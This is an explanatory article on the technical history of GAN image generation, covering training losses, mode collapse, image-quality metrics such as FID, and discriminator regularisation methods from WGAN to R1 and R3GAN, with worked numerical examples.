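# GAN image generation from ProGAN to StyleGAN, and what its progress suggested about forecasting AI

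## How a GAN learns and how its images are scored

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new data, most often images, resembling a collection of examples. Its generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and its discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the collection rather than the generator. Engineers train the two together, each against the current version of the other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues at the Université de Montréal proposed the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve.

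The first GANs made small grey faces. By the end of 2018, GANs were making faces 1,024 pixels wide that many viewers took for photographs. This progress is now used as an example in arguments about whether researchers saw it coming and whether it is relevant to how fast other AI abilities improve. The answers depend largely on what a GAN's two networks do and how the usual scores measure progress.

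### The two-network game

Both parts are neural networks, which are long formulas with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer also represents images as numbers, and a colour picture 64 pixels on each side takes 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 of them. Training a network starts with choosing a quantity to reduce, called the loss. Each training step calculates how a small increase in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The full list of these rates of change is the gradient. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

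The generator takes a list of random numbers, called the latent code, and produces an image. The code doesn't describe the wanted image, and any meaning its numbers have comes from training. A new code gives a new image, while repeating a code gives the same image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real.

One round of training in the 2014 procedure runs as follows:

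1. Draw a batch of latent codes, turn them into images with the generator, and draw an equally large batch of real images.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that its output rises on the real images and falls on the generated ones.
3. Draw new codes and adjust the generator slightly, so that the discriminator's output on the resulting images rises.

The procedure allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which requires the least computation. In step 3 the discriminator stays fixed, but the gradient passes through it. The calculation finds how the discriminator's output would change with each pixel, and then how each pixel would change with each parameter of the generator. The generator therefore never receives a real image. All its information about the training data comes through what the discriminator has learned, as Goodfellow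 explained in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017).

In symbols, the game is

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real image, z is a latent code, G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, D is the discriminator's output, and E is an average. The discriminator learns to raise V, and the generator learns to lower it, which it can do only through the second term. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, and very negative near 0, so a confident mistake by the discriminator lowers V sharply. If the discriminator were always right and fully confident, V would reach its maximum of 0. If it answered ½ for every image, V would be log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39.

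That second value is where the game ought to end. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against any fixed generator the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where the two p's measure how common an image is among real and among generated images. If some kind of image is three times as common in the real collection, the best answer is 0.75, and the generator's cost falls if it makes more of that kind. With the best discriminator always in place, the lowest value of V is −log 4, and V reaches it only when the generator matches the real distribution exactly, full variety included.

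The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the generator's distribution can change freely. In practice, training changes the networks' parameters only a little at a time. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* said there was no theoretical reason to expect that the game would or would not converge under those conditions.

The formula also needed a change before it was much use. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D) becomes almost flat. The discriminator computes a raw score and converts it into a probability D, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score has size D. At D = 0.01 the slope is 0.01, so the generator gets its weakest correction when its images are worst. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The slope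 of this "non-saturating" loss has size 1 − D, which is 0.99 in the same situation, about a hundred times as large. The resting point stays the same, but the game is no longer zero-sum and a single V no longer describes it. The tutorial describes the motivation for the change as heuristic.

Textbook accounts and Goodfellow disagree about how evenly matched the two networks need to be. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) teaches that they must improve at the same pace, because too strong a discriminator leaves the generator without a usable gradient and too strong a generator exploits the discriminator's weak spots. Goodfellow thought a strong discriminator was desirable, since only an optimal one correctly estimates the ratio of real to generated images. He thought vanishing gradients should be fixed by choosing a loss function whose gradient doesn't vanish.

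### The images of 2014 and 2015

The 2014 experiments used three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), the Toronto Face Database, and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs 32 pixels wide). Most of the networks were fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next and the design takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that their images were "at least competitive" with those from existing methods, and their scores supported this. They estimated how probable the model made unseen real images, with higher scores being better. The GAN scored 225 on digits against 214 for the best rival, and 2,057 on faces against 2,110 for a rival. They warned that the estimate was noisy and worked badly on data with many dimensions.

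The first GAN therefore performed about as well as older techniques, on easy images. In their survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision*, Wang, She and Ward (2019) judge that its fully connected design did not carry over well to more complex images. In 2015, competitors more bluntly described the results as "noisy and incomprehensible".

Those competitors were Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, and their design, DCGAN, became the template for most GANs of the next few years. It uses convolution, in which a layer slides one small pattern of weights across the whole image, so that a detector for, say, an edge works the same way everywhere. Earlier attempts to scale up GANs with convolutional networks had failed, but after a long search Radford and colleagues found rules that usually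 kept training stable. Both networks resize images with learned convolutions instead of fixed averaging, neither has fully connected hidden layers, and most layers use batch normalisation, which rescales their values to a standard mean and spread across each batch. The generator turns a latent code of 100 numbers into a 4 × 4 grid, then doubles the grid's width and height four times to reach 64 × 64 pixels.

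They trained it separately on just over 3 million bedroom photographs and about 350,000 cropped faces from the web. To address the concern that the generator might merely memorize its training images, they removed about 275,000 near-duplicates from the bedroom set and showed samples generated after a single pass through the data.

The researchers' findings about the generator's internal workings mattered as much as the pictures. Moving gradually from one latent code to another produced a smooth series of plausible bedrooms, including one in which a blank wall slowly turned into a giant window. Codes could also be combined by adding and subtracting. When the researchers started with the code for a man with glasses, subtracted the code for a man without glasses and added the code for a woman without glasses, the generator drew a woman with glasses. This worked only when they averaged three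 codes for each concept, because single codes gave unstable results. In another test, they switched off the internal features associated with windows, and the generator mostly drew bedrooms without windows, sometimes putting a door or a mirror in the gap. No one had labelled glasses or windows for the network. Training was still somewhat unstable, and in longer runs part of the network sometimes collapsed into a single oscillating pattern.

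### Two kinds of collapse

In mode collapse, the generator produces only a small part of the variety in the training data, though each image may look fine. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, using points on a plane instead of images. The real points formed eight clusters in a ring. An ordinary GAN put nearly all its points on one cluster, then another, moving around the ring without ever covering all eight at once.

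The alternating updates cause this. If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, a different one scores highest, and the generator's output shifts to it. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) adds that a discriminator that processes one image at a time can't detect that all the images are alike, so the gradient doesn't push identical outputs apart.

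According to the tutorial, GANs rarely collapse completely onto one image. Partial collapse is common, and produces batches of pictures with the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog. Metz and colleagues measured this loss of variety using images that each combined three handwritten digits, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. An ordinary GAN produced about 31 of them on average when its discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and 628 when it was half the generator's size.

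Missing objects are harder to notice in photographs. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared the objects in generated church scenes with those in the training photographs and found too few people, cars and fences in the generated scenes. The generator left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, which is partly why the average picture looked good. Anyone who judges a GAN by a page of attractive samples will tend to miss these omissions, and may even prefer a generator that omits more.

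Training collapse differs from mode collapse in that the whole run breaks down. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes it in large generators at the AI company DeepMind. In a typical run, the breakdown came after 200,000 training steps, and image quality went from its best level to its worst within a few hundred more. A generator with mode collapse can still produce a convincing image of a dog, but after training collapse its images are useless, and more training does not restore their quality.

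### Inception Score and FID

Most machine learning systems have a loss that falls as the system improves. A GAN has two networks that train against each other, each with its own loss. Because each loss depends on an opponent that is also changing, neither shows whether the images are getting better. People can rate the images, but their ratings vary with the set-up and with how motivated they are. Researchers therefore began scoring the images with Inception, a neural network trained to classify images using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

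Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score (IS). For each generated image x, the classifier gives a list of probabilities p(y|x) over the possible labels y. Averaging these lists over all generated images gives p(y). The score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y|x) \log \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}\right)$$

A high score requires recognisable images from many classes. With ten labels, if the classifier assigns 100% to one label for every image and the images are spread evenly over the ten, each image contributes log(1/0.1) = log 10, and the score is 10. If it assigns 100% to "dog" for every image, each individual list equals the average list, so the logarithm is 0 and the score is 1. The score is also 1 if every image is a blur for which the classifier assigns 10% to each label.

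With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the maximum score is 1,000, but real photographs score far lower. Brock and colleagues measured 233 for ImageNet's training photographs at 128 × 128 pixels and 166 for comparable photographs held back from training. The training photographs scored higher because the classifier had trained on them and classified them more confidently, so 166 is the fairer target for a generator.

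The score's formula doesn't use the real images, so a generator that kept repeating one perfect image per class would get full marks. The score also suits face generators poorly, because variety among faces raises it only if the classifier happens to give them different labels. Salimans and colleagues advised using it as a rough guide and warned that a generator trained directly to raise it would produce images that merely fool the classifier.

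Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, brought the real images in. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) ignores the classifier's labels and takes the list of numbers from a layer just before them, which encodes visual features. Collect these lists for the real images and for, usually, 50,000 generated ones. Summarise each collection by its mean m and its covariance C (how much the features vary, and vary together), and treat each as a bell-shaped Gaussian cloud. The FID is the squared distance between the clouds:

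$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript w marks real-world data, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and 0 means the two summaries are identical.

With a single feature the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Let the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated data mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The distance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Half the total comes from images that are off target and half from lost variety, and the formula charges the same for both. Quite different generators can therefore share a score:

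| Generated data | Mean | Standard deviation | Cost of the offset | Cost of lost variety | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off target, full variety | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Somewhat off, half the variety | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| On target, little variety | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. For a sense of scale, a DCGAN with ordinary training reached an FID of 21.4 on those celebrity faces and 70.4 on bedrooms. Small differences in FID deserve little weight, because Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, saw it move by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training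 iterations of the same network.

### Precision and recall

In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) objected that a single score does not distinguish between different kinds of failure, so they measured precision and recall separately. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of the real variety that the generator can produce. A generator that produces the same realistic face every time has high precision but almost no recall.

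The version most relevant to face generators is that of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, all five of whom gave the chipmaker Nvidia as an affiliation. They turn 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into feature lists with another classifier, so that each image becomes a point in a space of many dimensions. Around each real point they draw a sphere just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. The spheres together mark out the territory of real images, and precision is the fraction of generated points that fall inside it. For recall they swap the roles, draw the spheres around generated points, and count the real points inside:

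$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi_g \in \Phi_g} f(\phi_g, \Phi_r) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r} f(\phi_r, \Phi_g)$$

Φ_r and Φ_g are the sets of real and generated points, and f is 1 when a point lies in at least one sphere of the other set and 0 otherwise.

They applied this to several configurations of StyleGAN, Nvidia's 2018 face generator. Two had almost the same FID, although one made high-quality faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all broken. The two differed clearly in precision. It is hard to think of a use for which the broken faces would be better, so FID's failure to distinguish the two is a fault and not just a matter of taste.

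The replacement is sensitive to outliers. A real image far from all the others gets a very large sphere, so a poor generated image can fall inside it and count as realistic. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) lists later variants, including coverage, which its designers proposed because of this sensitivity.

### Aligned faces and ImageNet

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset, and the two most important datasets here pose very different tasks. In a set of aligned faces, software has cropped and rotated every photograph so that the eyes and mouth fall at nearly the same pixels. The generator has to learn only one layout, and every training image is an example of it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 photographs each, taken from any angle and distance. A generator has to learn a thousand kinds of object, with far fewer examples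 of each than a face generator has of faces. Brock and colleagues described a standard set of 30,000 faces as "highly constrained" by comparison. Mode collapse, in which a GAN tends to lose variety, adds to the difficulty of ImageNet because its images are more varied.

The early results match this. Salimans and colleagues trained an unmodified DCGAN on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels and got plausible colours and textures but no objects. Their improved version produced fur, eyes and noses that did not form a whole animal. Goodfellow's tutorial shows generated animals with the wrong number of body parts and a cow that stands on four legs and on two at the same time.

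Face datasets are easier for a GAN to learn because their images are cropped and each shows a single subject. In ImageNet, where faces are not aligned, human faces are among the hardest subjects to generate, along with crowds. Dogs are among the easiest, because almost a hundred of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, which gives the GAN many examples, and because the breeds differ largely in texture.

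A result on faces is therefore no substitute for one on ImageNet, even when both are FIDs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that an ImageNet generator had a good FID on lemons and on broccoli although it missed much of their variety, because photographs of lemons differ so little that missing some of the variety adds little to the distance FID measures. ImageNet generators also usually receive the class label along with the latent code, and face generators do not get this extra help. For that reason, Brock and colleagues considered it improper to compare the two kinds of network directly.

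## Why early training failed and how the discriminator was restrained

Unreliable training was the main practical obstacle in the first years of GANs, and DCGAN's design rules only partly solved it. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups looked for the cause in the mathematics of the game between the generator and the discriminator. Most of their fixes left the generator alone and restrained the discriminator, using either a new loss or a limit on how steeply its output could change with its input.

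### When real and generated images hardly overlap

In practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator got better, even though the 2014 proof implies that engineers should train the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step. Arjovsky and Bottou gave a geometric explanation for this in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017).

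A 64-by-64 colour image is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. DCGAN computes each image from a latent code of 100 numbers, so its images can fill at most a 100-dimensional surface in that space. Real photographs also occupy a very thin region, since nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. The two regions are like threads in a room, which may cross at a point but will almost never run along each other, and the slightest nudge would separate them if they did. Arjovsky and Bottou proved the equivalent for surfaces in many dimensions, so real and generated images overlap, if at all, on a set so small that the chance of any image landing there is zero.

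A perfect discriminator therefore exists. It outputs 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones. Its output is constant around almost every image, so the generator gets no gradient from it.

The loss has the same fault. With the best discriminator in place, the value of the 2014 game is

$$V(D^*, G) = 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) - 2\log 2$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Without overlap it equals log 2 however close the two sets of images lie, and V equals 0. A generator whose faces are each off by one barely visible shade pays the same cost as one that produces static.

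Real discriminators are never perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the generator's gradient for nearly perfect ones. If the discriminator's output and slope together lie within ε of the perfect discriminator's, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters. As the discriminator improves, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, from 0.111M at ε = 0.1 to 0.0101M at ε = 0.01.

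They checked this on DCGANs trained for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. They froze each generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator whose samples already looked good. In what they called the best case, the generator's gradient under the original loss shrank by five orders of magnitude in 4,000 discriminator steps.

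To avoid vanishing gradients, Goodfellow proposed the non-saturating loss, under which the generator maximises log D. Arjovsky and Bottou found that this loss makes the gradients unstable instead. The gradient of log D is the gradient of D divided by D, and near a perfect discriminator both values are tiny and mostly error. If the two errors are independent random noise, the resulting update has infinite variance. They conceded that this assumption is too strong, but their measurements also showed instability. As the new discriminators improved, the gradients became larger and noisier, and updating the generator with them made the samples visibly worse. The gradients grew for every generator except the one that had already converged.

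The same analysis offered a reason for mode collapse. Against an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss pushes the generator to reduce

$$\text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\text{JSD}(p_g, p_{\text{data}})$$

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalizes images unlike any real one but barely penalizes leaving out kinds of real image. The second term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions of real and generated images apart. The first term's uneven penalties would explain why GANs that trained at all made sharp pictures with little variety. However, the derivation assumes that the distributions overlap, while vanishing gradients arise when they don't, so it is better evidence about the loss's general tendency than about any actual training run.

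### The Wasserstein loss

To avoid this problem, *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed a different measure of the gap between distributions, the Wasserstein or "earth mover" distance. If one distribution is a pile of earth and the other is the shape it should take, the distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves.

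"Wasserstein GAN" illustrated the difference with two parallel vertical lines a distance θ apart, one for the real data and one for the generator's output. The earth mover distance is |θ|, because every grain has to travel that far. When the gap between the lines narrows from 0.5 to 0.1, the earth mover distance falls by the same amount, which gives the generator a signal that it is moving the right way. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, about 0.69, at both gaps and drops to 0 only when the lines coincide.

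Searching every possible way of moving the earth is impractical for images, but a theorem from transport mathematics gives an equivalent that a network can estimate:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\lVert f \rVert_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

Here f gives each image a score, which can be any number, not just a probability. The condition under "max" requires f to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two images a distance d apart may differ by at most d. Without this requirement, scaling up the scores could make the difference arbitrarily large. The best f under this limit for two lines 0.5 apart is a ramp that drops by 0.5 from one line to the other. The ramp has slope 1 the whole way, so the generator gets an equally strong training signal at any distance.

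In a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), the discriminator serves as f, and Arjovsky and colleagues called it a critic because it no longer classifies. They trained it for five steps for every generator step. To limit its slope, they clipped its weights after each critic step, resetting any outside the range −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer end. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit, but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough.

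When WGAN was trained on bedroom photographs, the critic's loss fell as the samples improved, which no earlier GAN loss had reliably done. WGAN also trained generators that failed or collapsed under the standard method, including one without batch normalisation and one without convolutions. Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse in any experiment. They argued that fully training the critic prevents it, because collapse depends on a discriminator that has not kept up with the generator in training. WGAN training was still sometimes unstable at high learning rates, or when the critic used Adam (a popular method of setting step sizes) with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

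### Gradient penalty and spectral normalisation

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) attributed many of WGAN's remaining failures to weight clipping. In their tests, clipping pushed most weights to the two ends of the allowed range, and the resulting critics captured only crude features of the data. In a 12-layer critic, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer, depending on the clipping limit.

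Their replacement, WGAN-GP, measures the slope directly and charges the critic for deviating from 1:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_g}[D(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The critic minimises L. The first two terms are the Wasserstein loss, and the third is the gradient penalty, with λ = 10. Checking the slope everywhere is impossible, so the penalty uses points x̂ sampled on straight lines between a real image and a generated one. The target slope is 1 because the ideal critic, like the ramp, has slope 1 along lines joining matching real and generated points. A slope of 1.5 or 0.5 at a sampled point gives a penalty of 10 × 0.5² = 2.5.

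Spectral normalisation limits the slope by construction instead of by a charge. It comes from Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Each layer of the discriminator multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, and the most that W can stretch any input is its spectral norm σ(W). Before each use, the method divides the matrix by that number:

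$$\bar{W} = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)}, \qquad \sigma(W) = \max_{h \neq 0} \frac{\lVert W h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

In common designs, the steps between the matrices don't stretch anything, so the slope of the whole network can't exceed the product of the layers' norms. Three layers that each stretch by up to 2 could together stretch by up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but after normalisation the limit is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Computing σ(W) exactly at every update would be slow, so the method keeps a running estimate and improves it slightly each time, which adds little computation.

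Miyato and colleagues argued that spectral normalisation has several advantages over gradient penalties and weight clipping. A gradient penalty limits the slope only near the current real and generated images, and the generated ones keep changing, while spectral normalisation limits it everywhere. The penalty also needs an additional pass through the network to compute the slope. Clipping tends to leave each layer responding to very few features of an image, whereas spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by a single number, which preserves the relative strengths of all its features. In practice, though, the usual shortcut for convolutional layers doesn't guarantee a slope of at most 1. Miyato and colleagues mostly used spectral normalisation with the ordinary non-saturating loss, so the method doesn't depend on the Wasserstein distance.

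### The smallest possible GAN

Limiting the discriminator's slope does not by itself make training settle. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) showed this with a GAN that has only two parameters. All the real data are at 0, and the generator always outputs its one parameter, t. The discriminator gives a point x the score D(x) = px, so its one parameter, p, is its slope. Training should end with t = 0, where the generator matches the data, and p = 0, where the discriminator scores every point the same.

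Under the linear loss that WGAN uses, the discriminator raises the real score minus the generated score, D(0) − D(t) = −pt, and the generator lowers it. The rate of change of −pt is −t with respect to p and −p with respect to t. With both networks moving at once in steps of 0.1, the updates are

$$t_{\text{new}} = t + 0.1\,p, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = p - 0.1\,t$$

From t = 1 and p = 0, the first step gives t = 1 and p = −0.1. The second gives t = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and p = −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. The slope p is now negative, so points nearer 0 score higher and the generator moves left, toward the data. But p keeps falling while t is positive. After 16 steps the generator has reached the data, at t = −0.03, and the slope is near its steepest, at −1.08. The generator overshoots, the discriminator has to reverse its slope, and the cycle repeats on the other side.

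The distance from the solution, √(t² + p²), grows at every step. Squaring the updates and adding them gives

$$t_{\text{new}}^2 + p_{\text{new}}^2 = (t + 0.1p)^2 + (p - 0.1t)^2 = 1.01\,(t^2 + p^2)$$

because the cross terms +0.2tp and −0.2tp cancel. Each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. If the networks take turns, as in ordinary GAN training, the pair circles the solution indefinitely instead of spiralling outwards.

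The remedy of Mescheder and colleagues is a gradient penalty at real images only, with a target slope of 0. They called it R1:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\lVert \nabla D(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

The discriminator's slope in the small GAN is p, so R1 is γp²/2, and its rate of change is γp. With strength γ = 1, the discriminator's update gains a term −0.1p that pulls the slope towards zero:

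$$t_{\text{new}} = t + 0.1\,p, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,p - 0.1\,t$$

Each step now multiplies the pair (t, p) by the matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.9). Its eigenvalues, the numbers that determine the long-run growth or decay, are 0.95 ± 0.087i. Their size is √(0.95² + 0.0075) = √0.91 ≈ 0.954, so the distance shrinks by about 4.6% a step on average. The pair still circles, but inwards:

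| Step | t, no penalty | p, no penalty | Distance, no penalty | t, with R1 | p, with R1 | Distance, with R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 1.01 | 0.99 | −0.19 | 1.01 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 1.08 | 0.32 | −0.54 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100 | −1.41 | 0.85 | 1.64 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The target of 0 matters because any slope that remains once the generator matches the data pushes it away again, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) also explains. WGAN-GP penalises any critic slope other than 1, including 0, the only slope at which training could stop. Plain WGAN with a fixed number of critic steps doesn't converge either. Its best critic has slope −1 when t is just above 0 and +1 when t is just below, and gradual updates can't follow that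 jump.

It is less certain how far the toy example applies to practical GANs. Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 makes training converge for general networks, but only if training starts close enough to the solution, the steps are small, and the generator can match the data exactly. They acknowledged that WGAN-GP worked well in practice despite failing on their example, and left the reason to future research. In their image experiments, training without a penalty soon ended in mode collapse on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on faces 1,024 pixels wide, while R1 kept it stable on both. Brock and colleagues later found that R1 also stabilised much larger networks but greatly reduced image quality.

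### Two comparisons under equal tuning

By late 2017 researchers had published many GAN losses, usually with evidence that the new loss beat older ones. Such comparisons are easy to bias unintentionally, because GANs are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the step size. A team that tunes its own method for weeks but runs rival methods at default settings will probably get better results from its own.

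*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GANs after tuning them equally. The Google Brain team used the same network design for all of them except BEGAN, because it needs a different kind of discriminator. They tried 100 random settings for each method on each of four datasets, then retrained the one with the best FID 50 times from different random starting weights. In a second experiment, they tried only 50 settings, from narrower ranges that had worked on one of the datasets. Repeating the study would take a single graphics processor about 6.85 years.

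The average FIDs of the best settings were:

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2014 loss | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares loss | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN (penalty near real images) | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
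| BEGAN (discriminator reconstructs images) | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

No method was best on every dataset; WGAN-GP, for example, was best on faces and worst on digits. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the methods could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and they found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating loss from 2014. A weak method could beat a strong one if it had a larger tuning budget. They suggested that improvements might come more from computing power and tuning than from fundamental changes in the algorithm. They also recommended that researchers report the whole spread of scores at a given budget instead of the single best.

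The study's results support a weaker conclusion than the one in its abstract. WGAN had a lower, and therefore better, average score than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets. The gap was negligible on digits but 13.7 points on faces, where WGAN-GP led the non-saturating loss by 25 points. Repeated runs typically varied by only 2 or 3 points. However, good settings for the non-saturating loss carried over from one dataset to another better than WGAN's did, which matters to anyone who can't run a new search for each dataset.

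In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, first released as *The GAN Landscape*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) moved to harder data, using bedrooms and celebrity faces at 128 × 128 pixels as well as CIFAR-10. They varied the loss and the restraint on the discriminator separately, comparing three losses (non-saturating, Wasserstein and least-squares) and six ways of restraining or rescaling the discriminator on two network designs. For tuning, they trained 24 settings from the literature five times each, plus 240 more chosen by an automated search guided by earlier results. They then compared the best 5% of models for each method.

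The non-saturating loss again worked well across datasets and settings. The choice of restraint mattered more. Spectral normalisation improved quality consistently, while the gradient penalty sometimes helped but needed careful tuning. In one comparison using the non-saturating loss, the gradient penalty took at least six attempts to reach an FID below 100, while spectral normalisation gave a better result in two. Batch normalisation in the discriminator, which DCGAN had used, made the results worse. Kurach and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation as the default, and adding a gradient penalty if enough compute was available. None of the methods fully removed the instability.

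Defenders of the newer losses can fairly reply that both studies, by tuning every loss equally on proven network designs, left out the main promised benefit, which was that the newer losses would work on a wider range of designs. Lucic and colleagues used a design close to DCGAN, which Radford, Metz and Chintala had found by searching for networks that worked with the standard loss. Gulrajani and colleagues had instead drawn 200 designs at random, varying in depth, width and other features, and trained each on ImageNet pictures 32 pixels wide. Their method, WGAN-GP, reached an Inception Score above 5 with 189 of the designs, compared with 42 for the standard loss. It scored above 7 with 109 designs, compared with 6. A method that works on many designs lets engineers try networks that would otherwise fail, even if it doesn't improve results on the usual design. Gulrajani and colleagues said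 that they had chosen the range of designs to show their method succeeding, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The comparisons may also have missed real differences. Lucic and colleagues warned that the methods might differ more with larger networks and harder images. Kurach and colleagues did not test R1, and they stopped the bedroom and face runs after 100,000 discriminator steps, though they noted that models with a gradient penalty would probably have improved with another 100,000.

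These replies are a better case for restraining the discriminator than for using the Wasserstein distance. Gulrajani and colleagues changed the loss and added the gradient penalty at the same time, so we can't tell from their 200 designs which change helped. Spectral normalisation and R1 both work with the ordinary loss, and DRAGAN adds a gradient penalty to it. The early diagnosis was right that an unrestrained discriminator is a problem, but replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence was only one of several ways to deal with it.

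### R3GAN's return to the theory

After 2018 the leading face generators combined the non-saturating loss with R1 and a growing collection of practical tricks. In January 2025 Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, argued that a better loss makes most of the tricks unnecessary. Their system, R3GAN, starts from a relativistic loss, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced in 2018. Instead of judging real and generated images separately, it judges each generated image against a real one. With scores that are higher for more realistic images, the game is

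$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x, z}\left[f\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\right], \qquad f(s) = -\log(1 + e^{-s})$$

The discriminator raises this value by scoring the real image of each pair above the generated one, and the generator lowers it by closing or reversing the gap.

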